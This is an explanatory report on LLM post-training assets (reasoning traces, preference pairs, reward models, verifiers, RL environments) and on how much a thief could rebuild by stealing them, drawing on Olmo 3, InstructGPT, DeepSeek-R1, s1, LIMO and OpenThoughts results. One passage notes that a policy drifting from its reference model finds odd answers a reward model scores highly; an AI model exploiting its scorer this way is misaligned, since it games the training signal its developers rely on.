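# Reward models, verifiers and preference data as targets for theft

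## What are reward models, verifiers and preference data, and what do they do in post-training?

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, writes working code and uses tools. Both phases adjust the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with a copy of the final weights and suitable computers can run the model immediately.

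During post-training, the developer builds up training material: example answers with the reasoning written out, records of which of two answers was better, models that score answers, written marking schemes, programs that check results, and practice tasks. A thief might want these assets to bring a weaker base model closer to the developer's product. Nobody has published an experiment that tests a real theft of this kind, so any estimate of what a thief would gain has to start from what each asset does in training.

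Leading labs disclose little of this. *Tulu 3* (2024) criticizes the frequent lack of open data or recipes for advances in post-training. The most complete recent account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute released every dataset, intermediate model and training program behind a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than the commercial models of 2026, and their scores don't carry over to them, but the order of the training stages and the form of the assets probably do.

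Two prompts serve as examples throughout. The maths prompt is "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?", and the answer is 46. The open-ended prompt is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which has no single right answer. OpenAI researchers published it as a sample in 2022.

### The pattern from 2022

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. They hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict those rankings. The team then trained the language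 model further on 31,000 prompts without human answers, using the reward model to score each attempt.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model followed instructions, which a base model often fails to do, even though it had no more knowledge than the larger one.

Current pipelines follow the same order but add long reasoning traces, preference pairs generated by other models, and verifiers for any task where a program can check the answer. They also use much more data. The demonstration set for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has 2.27 million examples, compared with 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT.

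### Imitation: demonstrations and reasoning traces

A base model continues text. Given the maths prompt it may produce an answer, or it may produce a second exercise, because web pages with one exercise often contain another. The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), replaces this habit with that of answering. The asset here is a file of records, and one of them might look like this:

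```
prompt:  How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?
trace:   There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5.
         The 6 multiples of 15 appear in both lists. 33 + 19 - 6 = 46.
answer:  46
```

The middle field is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Real traces run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and checks. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the trace and the answer, given the tokens before it. The record for the career prompt has the same format and ends with a good list of five ideas.

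Ettinger and colleagues wrote very little of this material by hand. They collected prompts from public datasets and generated most of the traces with two openly available reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For some coding problems, they generated up to 16 responses per prompt and used test cases to remove the wrong ones. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, so Olmo 3's first stage is a large distillation. A frontier lab has no stronger model to distill from, so its best traces presumably come from its own reinforcement learning or from paid experts, and would be harder for a thief to replace from public sources.

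Pre-training and post-training also overlap somewhat. Olmo 3's mid-training, a late part of its pre-training, uses 100 billion tokens that already include instruction data and reasoning traces. An attacker who downloads a recent "base model" may therefore start with some of the post-training work done.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

For the career prompt, imitation gives no way to learn that one decent list is better than another. A preference dataset supplies that comparison:

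```
prompt:    List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career
chosen:    1. Write down which tasks still hold your attention, and ask
              your manager for more of them. 2. ...
rejected:  1. Be positive. 2. Work harder. 3. ...
```

The maths prompt can have a pair too, say a sound derivation of 46 against one that forgets the overlap and arrives at 52.

Preference data are on-policy if the model being trained (the policy) wrote the answers, and off-policy if another model wrote them. *Tulu 3* describes a mixture in which the policy's own answers are compared with those of other models. The answers to Olmo 3's 200,000 preference prompts for reasoning are off-policy. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answers, and nobody judged the individual pairs.

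To turn pairs into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives every answer a hidden strength and lets the difference between two strengths fix the odds that one beats the other. The reward model is trained to minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; $D$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen career list scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The model then gives the chosen list a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were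 swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the chosen list's score relative to the rejected one's.

A reward model's file is much like any other language model's. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned GPT-3 by removing the final layer that produces text and having the network output one number instead. Its 6 billion parameters fill about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each.

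The score is a rough measure. The formula uses only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. People also disagree about which answers are better, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the other contractors' preferences with 69.6% accuracy.

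### Training against the score, and the tie to a reference model

With a reward model in hand, the developer can let the policy practise. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

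Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The first term is the expected reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this divergence.

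Training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. A policy that drifts far enough will find odd answers that the reward model scores highly even though they read badly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of this problem:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

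where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference model with its answers reweighted. Take a prompt with one good answer, worth a reward of 1, and one bad answer worth 0, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. If the reference model gives the good answer 20% of the time, the ideal policy gives it 65% of the time. If a weaker reference model gives it 0.1% of the time, the same reward model and the same $\beta$ lift it only to 0.7%.

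In theory, a smaller $\beta$ would improve the weak model more, taking it to 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. But training finds answers by sampling them from the model, and a model that almost never produces the good answer will rarely have one for the reward model to score highly. So the quality of the attacker's starting model matters even when the stolen scorer is perfect.

### Direct preference optimisation

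Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, though, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels and leaves a loss that involves nothing but the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference model:

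$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

For the career pair, training raises the probability of the chosen list and lowers that of the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training uses no separate scoring model and no sampling, so the preference file is the whole asset. The finished model also contains an implicit reward, which anyone who has both that model and the reference model can compute for any answer from the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

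A model can learn more from the contrast within a pair than from the better answer alone. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of their 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Training it further to imitate the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with the same answers paired with much worse ones from the small Qwen model, raised the average to 72.9. The policy apparently had nothing more to gain from imitating Qwen's answers but could still learn from the difference between good and bad ones.

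### Verifiers, grading models and environments

For the maths prompt a learned judge is unnecessary. The asset is a reference answer, "46", and a short program:

```
verify(response, reference):
    final = extract the final answer from response
    return 1 if final equals reference as a mathematical expression
    return 0 otherwise
```

Olmo 3's maths verifier works this way, using the algebra library SymPy to compare answers so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese reasoning model of that name, describes much the same check for scoring evaluations. Verifying code takes more computing resources because the verifier has to run the program against test cases. The Olmo team ran these tests on a commercial cloud service, partly because a single program could need more memory than their own machines had to spare. For prompts with formal constraints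 ("use at most 80 words"), small functions test each constraint, and the answer scores 1 only if it meets all of them.

None of these programs can grade an answer to the career prompt, so a grading model does it instead. Olmo 3 uses a Qwen model with a fixed instruction to rate the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. A developer can also give the grading model a rubric. One for the career prompt might award two points for five distinct ideas, two for at least one idea that the reader could start this week, and one for not assuming that the reader should resign. Such rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) cites existing methods for generating them automatically.

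An environment packages a task with its tools, starting state and verifier. In InstructGPT's environment, the model received one prompt, gave one answer and got one score, and then the episode ended. For a coding agent, the environment might be a software project with a known bug, a command line, and a test suite that passes only once the bug is fixed.

Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning of their reasoning models: about 30,000 each for maths and instruction following, 23,000 for code and 21,000 for general chat. The file of prompts and checks is small compared with the computing needed to train on it. In the 32-billion-parameter run, 20 machines only generated answers, while 8 did the training and spent three quarters of their time waiting.

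### Scoring answers against each other

A raw score is hard to learn from. Is 0.6 good for the career prompt? Older methods trained a further network, often as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO): sample several answers to the same prompt and score each one against the group. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

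$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. If three of eight attempts at the maths prompt reach 46, the mean reward is 0.375. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, by maximising

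$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{mean}_i\,\mathrm{mean}_t\;g_{i,t}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad g_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in answer $i$. The formula averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over prompts and sampled groups. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the answer. The clip function limits that ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in one update. The KL term is the same penalty for drift as before.

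*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, scored by a reward model, and a $\beta$ of 0.04. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect what data a model was trained on, used groups of 8 to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Olmo 3's own recipe drops both the KL term and the division by the standard deviation. The Olmo developers report that removing the KL term didn't destabilise training, and that the division gave too much weight to questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

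If all eight attempts at a prompt fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues therefore had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each prompt eight times before training and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. In this sense, a lab's collection of prompts and verifiers is tailored to a particular model at a particular stage of its training.

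### What each stage added

The table shows what the different assets contributed to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The last column gives the results after another 21 days of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
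| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

Most of the model's improvement in maths and code came from the first stage, imitating reasoning traces. Training on preference pairs then improved code and chat. Training with verifiers nearly doubled the score for following exact instructions, but the gain in chat quality disappeared. General knowledge hardly changed, as one would expect if it comes mainly from pre-training. These results are from one pipeline, which used traces from stronger models. A lab that relies more on reinforcement learning would see the gains divided differently between the stages.

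### What would count as reproducing a lab's post-training

"Reproducing" can mean at least three things, and a thief could succeed at one and fail at another.

Matching a lab's model on benchmark scores is the easiest goal to measure. Matching its behaviour also requires the copy to answer as the lab's model does, with similar judgement, tone and refusals, including on prompts that no benchmark contains. Two models can score almost the same on one test and very differently on another. For example, the longer-trained Olmo 3 scores 80.6 on the 2024 AIME competition and 68.1 on IFBench, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scores 80.8 and 37.3.

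A thief who can also repeat the process can post-train next year's base model without stealing anything new, but the stolen files alone may not be enough for that. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on new answers from the policy as it improves, because the old reward model may no longer be able to guide it. Ettinger and colleagues had to run several experiments to find good training settings for a given base model, since theory offers little help.

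*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers that kind of know-how. It contrasts weights, which a company can keep as files on secured servers, with techniques and design knowledge, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Post-training assets are files too, but much of their value for later models depends on the scattered knowledge of how to use them.

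For benchmark scores there is a simple measure, the share of the gap closed:

$$S = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{\ell - a_0}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the score of the attacker's model before it trains on the stolen assets, $a_1$ is its score afterwards, and $\ell$ is the score of the lab's finished model. If the attacker's model goes from 40 to 70 by training on stolen traces, and the lab's model scores 80, the attacker has closed 30 points of a 40-point gap, so $S$ is 75%.

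This measure is unreliable when the initial gap is small. The Olmo team found that repeated runs of the same model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a share computed on a two-point gap is too noisy to use. The choice of starting point matters even more, because an attacker could also improve a model with free public data such as Olmo 3's post-training set. If the attacker in the example could have reached 60 with public data, the stolen traces account for only the last 10 points, a quarter of the original gap.

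## How much of a model's skill can be rebuilt from stolen reasoning traces?

A thief can use reasoning traces with less work than any other post-training asset. A file of prompts, traces and answers is already in the format used for supervised fine-tuning, so the thief needs only a base model, a standard training program and some rented processors. Training doesn't require a reward model or a program to check answers. Researchers call the model that wrote the traces the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

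Fine-tuning a model on stolen traces costs little compared with the original training. *DeepSeek-R1* puts R1's post-training at 147,000 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor), or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 traces in 7 GPU hours, which would cost $14 at the same price. Their run on 59,000 traces took 394 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of traces, 800,000 would take about 5,300 hours and cost about $11,000.

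The trace files are also small. R1's traces average about 6,100 tokens in the sample used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026). At roughly four characters per token, a thousand such traces take up about 25 megabytes and a million about 25 gigabytes.

A thief's gain from reasoning traces is easier to estimate than the gain from any other asset, because researchers have trained many student models on traces that they generated with open models or collected through public interfaces. Their findings also apply to stolen traces, since a student learns the same things from a trace however it was obtained. The main uncertainty is whether a student would learn more from a frontier lab's traces than from the ones in these studies, which were mostly generated by models from 2024 and 2025.

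### From 800,000 traces to 817

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Among the fine-tuned models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from May 2024, scored 9.3%.

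DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could bring the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to the level of the student trained on traces. This comparison matters to an attacker because reinforcement learning is the main alternative to copying. After more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems, the model scored 47.0. *DAPO* (2025) reports a score of 50 from the same base in half as many steps, using an improved version of GRPO, while the plain version reached only 30. The student trained on traces still scores more than 20 points higher than the DAPO model.

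Muennighoff and colleagues then tested how few traces were enough. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They cut the set to 1,000 by dropping badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampling across 50 subject areas with a preference for long traces. Training the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these examples raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0. The score reached 56.7 when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

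The next table compares these results for the same family of 32-billion-parameter models. The first column gives the results Muennighoff and colleagues report for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek started from the base model instead, so the first column only approximates the starting point for DeepSeek's two columns.

| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning, no traces | 1,000 Gemini traces | 800,000 R1 samples | R1 itself |
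|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition maths) | 84.0 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

Training on 1,000 reasoning traces for seven GPU hours matched the results of DeepSeek's long reinforcement learning run. Increasing the training set to 800,000 samples added 22 points on AIME but fewer than six on GPQA.

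Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples in *LIMO*. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed. For each problem, they chose the best-organised solution from those written by people and by several models, including R1. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on this set raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.5 to 57.1, while fine-tuning the original model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a public maths dataset lowered its score to 6.5.

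### Working out the share of the gap

*s1* suits the measure from the previous section, because all its traces came from one teacher. The student started at 26.7 and finished at 50.0, and the teacher scored 60.0:

$$S = \frac{50.0 - 26.7}{60.0 - 26.7} = \frac{23.3}{33.3} \approx 70\%.$$

The student went from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15, and the teacher got 18, so the student closed 70% of the gap. The gap is only ten questions, so one lucky or unlucky answer from the student changes that share by ten percentage points. With extra thinking time, the student got 17 and the share rose to 90%. The starting score is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 16.5%, averaged over 16 attempts per question, while Muennighoff and colleagues made only one attempt. With that lower starting score, the share without extra thinking time would be 77%.

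The same calculation for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student gives 86% on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA. This order makes sense because AIME problems need long, careful reasoning from school mathematics that the base model already knows. GPQA also tests specialist knowledge, which the traces convey only where they happen to mention it.

All of these figures include any skill the attacker could have gained without stolen traces. DeepSeek published R1, so anyone can generate traces with it, and imitating public examples was enough to bring Olmo 3 to 66.2 on the 2025 AIME.

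### How many traces, and from which teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments to find out what makes a good set of traces. They changed one choice at a time, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples each time, and then scaled up the best recipe to 1.2 million examples.

The number of training examples mattered a great deal for a student of this size. The project's successive 7-billion-parameter models scored 14.3 on AIME 2024 with 17,000 examples, 29.3 with 114,000, 60.7 with a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved along the way, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole rise. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the same 17,000 examples scored 63.3, according to figures that Muennighoff and colleagues collected. A thief could get much of the benefit from a small fraction of a lab's traces with a large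 base model, but would need most of them with a small one.

The choice of traces also matters. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student on 1,000 traces picked at random, it scored 36.7% on AIME, well short of the 50.0% it reached with their selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but AIME had only 30 questions, so the difference between the selected set and the full set is well within the noise. Stealing the selection is therefore much more useful to a thief who can take only a few traces than to one who can take them all.

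Wrong answers in the traces do surprisingly little harm. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing incorrect or poor answers, and none clearly beat training on the full set. Only 53.6% of the selected answers in *s1* were correct, by the researchers' own grading. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training on R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems, again without removing the 15% or so that were wrong.

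The organisation of a trace seems to matter more than the details of each step. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades, according to how well they ordered the steps, explained the difficult ones and checked their own work. Students trained on the top grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the bottom grade. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments with deliberately damaged traces that support the same conclusion. This makes a stolen file easier to use, since a thief without the lab's verifiers can train on the traces without checking them.

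A would-be thief should worry more that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues compared three reasoning models as teachers, and the best was QwQ-32B, a small open model from Alibaba. Students trained on its traces averaged 1.9 points more than R1's students when the researchers varied the teacher for code, and 2.6 points more when they varied it for maths. R1 itself beats QwQ by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced far worse students than either.

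A lab's better model therefore doesn't automatically produce better traces for teaching other models. Its traces may be too terse or idiosyncratic for a weaker student, and the lab had no reason to tailor them to one. But Guha and colleagues compared only three teachers, with moderate gaps between them. If no public model can solve a problem, a stolen trace that solves it has no free substitute.

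### Traces, answers and summaries

Imitation looked much less promising in 2023, when *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* examined open models trained to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The copies took on the original's style and persona and followed instructions better, and crowd workers had trouble telling the difference, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The paper concluded that strong base models were the real competitive advantage, but that a rival with an equally good base could easily copy the rest.

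Two things have changed since then. Base models contain far more mathematics and code, and the material to imitate now includes the reasoning as well as the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues separate the second change from the first. They trained two recent students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on up to five kinds of material for about 10,000 problems from the OpenThoughts collection. With R1 as the teacher, the five were:

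- R1's final answers;
- its answers with short summaries of its reasoning;
- full traces and answers from a much weaker open model with 1.5 billion parameters;
- R1's answers with artificial traces, which another model had reconstructed from the answers and summaries;
- R1's answers with its actual traces.

In the table, "artificial" traces are those made with the help of the weaker model, the more realistic case for an attacker. R1 itself scores 91.6 on MATH-500, 87.1 on JEEBench and 74.9 on LiveCodeBench.

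| Training material | MATH-500: Qwen | MATH-500: Llama | JEEBench: Qwen | JEEBench: Llama | LiveCodeBench: Qwen | LiveCodeBench: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Weaker model's traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 | 22.9 | 9.1 |
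| Reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 8.8 |
| R1's actual traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse on every test. Its MATH-500 score fell from 71.2 to 61.0, and even training on R1's actual traces raised it by only one point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already tuned this model for MATH-500, in which case almost any further training would disrupt that tuning. The answers may also do harm by teaching the student to state a result without the working it needs to reach it. Either way, the 2023 finding still holds for students trained only on finished answers.

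Full traces helped much more, at least for Qwen, whose JEEBench score rose to 43.7, about 22 points above the version trained on answers alone and 20 above the version that also had summaries. Users of most commercial reasoning models see only answers and summaries, so a lab's stored traces contain the most useful training material. Outsiders can still get part of the benefit without those files, since reconstructed traces recovered about half of the gain on JEEBench and slightly more than half of the one-point gain on MATH-500.

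Training closed a much smaller share of the gap here than in *s1*. Qwen rose from 28.3 to 43.7 on JEEBench, which closed 26% of the gap to R1, and it closed 9% on LiveCodeBench. Llama closed 35% of its gap on MATH-500 and 10% on JEEBench. This is probably mostly because the students were small and were trained on few traces. Guha and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 1.2 million examples from QwQ, and it scored 72.4 on JEEBench, which would close 75% of the same gap if the two teams' scores are comparable.

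Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model whose full traces nobody outside the company can see. Qwen did very badly after training on its answers and summaries, scoring 19.8 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on JEEBench. Training on traces reconstructed with R1's help brought Qwen to 43.7 on JEEBench, but R1's own traces, which are free, produced the same score. GPT-5.4 mini and R1 do about equally well on these tests, so the attacker had nothing more to gain there from the commercial model. Nobody has published the experiment that matters most for theft at a frontier lab, in which a student trains on the full traces of a model far ahead of every open one.

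### Small students and well-prepared bases

Traces can be too hard for a student model to learn from. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) measures this as a "learnability gap", which is the student's score after training on long traces minus its score after training on short ones. It makes the same comparison between traces from a large teacher and a small one. The gap is often negative for small students, meaning they score lower after training on the longer or more expert traces than on the simpler ones. The problem is greater for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and smaller for models that specialise in mathematics. The survey cited above puts the size limit at about 3 billion parameters.

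DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 on AIME, which appears to contradict this. But DeepSeek built it on a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and models of that kind cope best with long traces.

Small models may also improve more from reinforcement learning than from distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the same questions for both. All but one improved more with reinforcement learning, and the exception was again a maths-specialised Qwen. *LIMR* (2025) also finds reinforcement learning particularly effective for smaller models with little data. DeepSeek found the opposite at 32 billion parameters. The distillation in the 2026 comparison was light, with one pass over the data and settings taken from *s1*, so a larger set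 of traces might have changed the outcome.

An attacker able to break into a major lab would presumably have a larger model to train, and could use both distillation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its student models' training only to show what distillation could do alone, and expected that adding it would improve the models substantially.

A more serious complication is that the results depend on how much the base model already knows. Ye and colleagues also trained an older Qwen model, with the same architecture and 32 billion parameters, on their 817 examples. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and about 60 on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1 and 94.8. The two models differ mainly in their pre-training data, which included much more mathematics and code for the newer one. Muennighoff and colleagues think that their thousand traces activated an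 ability the base model had acquired in pre-training, and it is hard to see how else so little data could have had so large an effect.

If reasoning traces mainly activate abilities the base model already has, the high shares of the gap overstate how much skill the traces carry. Any decent set of traces would have produced some of the improvement, and a base model without the ability would gain little from even the best ones. A base like Olmo 3's has already been trained on reasoning traces, so an attacker who starts from it would need stolen traces that add something new. The studies that used a thousand examples can't show how well stolen traces would do that. In *OpenThoughts*, a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving as the number of examples rose from 114,000 to a million, which suggests that traces also teach new skills, at least in a model of that size.

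### Beyond maths and contest problems

Nearly all this evidence comes from short problems with a single checkable answer. Within that range, the improvements extend to kinds of problems that weren't in the training data. Training on the 817 maths examples raised the GPQA score of Ye and colleagues' student model from 48.0 to 66.7. It also raised the model's scores on Chinese-language maths exams, though the training data contained no Chinese problems. But the model gained less than four points on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems.

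Scores on tests of obscure knowledge hardly changed. Guha and colleagues' best model scored 10.2 on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and no other model in their comparison scored above 12.7. Training on reasoning traces can improve how a student model uses the knowledge it already has, but the traces leave out most of what the teacher model learned in pre-training.

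Results for programming are mixed. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student did well, scoring 57.2 on LiveCodeBench against R1's 65.9. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on R1's actual traces, its score fell from 13.1 to 9.8. They attribute the weak coding results to the mathematical style of the reasoning and to differences in format. Long reasoning also hindered Llama on simple functions. When they trained it on answers without reasoning for the coding prompts and kept reconstructed traces for the rest, its score on a set of short Python functions rose from 20.7 to 51.2, though its score on the harder LiveCodeBench problems fell from 10.0 to 5.3.

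There is even less evidence that reasoning traces can rebuild the skills that make the commercial models of 2026 valuable, such as working for hours on software projects, running commands and reading the results. DeepSeek reported its students' results only for maths, science and contest programming, and the other studies here also test only problems that a model answers in one go. Even R1 had made little progress in practical software engineering. It solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without long reasoning that DeepSeek built on the same base. DeepSeek attributed the weak results to the small amount of software engineering data in its reinforcement learning.

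Copying may work less well on long tasks. A trace of an agent's session records only what the teacher did in the situations the teacher reached. A mistake the teacher wouldn't have made can put the student in a situation the traces don't cover. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes a hundred steps, any error is fatal, and errors are independent. A teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while a student that manages 98% finishes 13%, even though the two would look almost identical on single problems. Real agents can often repair their mistakes, which reduces the effect, and a lab's traces might include repairs that a student could learn from.

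## What can a thief do with stolen preference data or a stolen reward model?

Preference data and reward models record which answers a lab's contractors, staff or grading models judged better. A thief can use either one to train a base model towards those judgements. The gain depends more on what the thief's model can already do than it would with reasoning traces, which show a model what to write.

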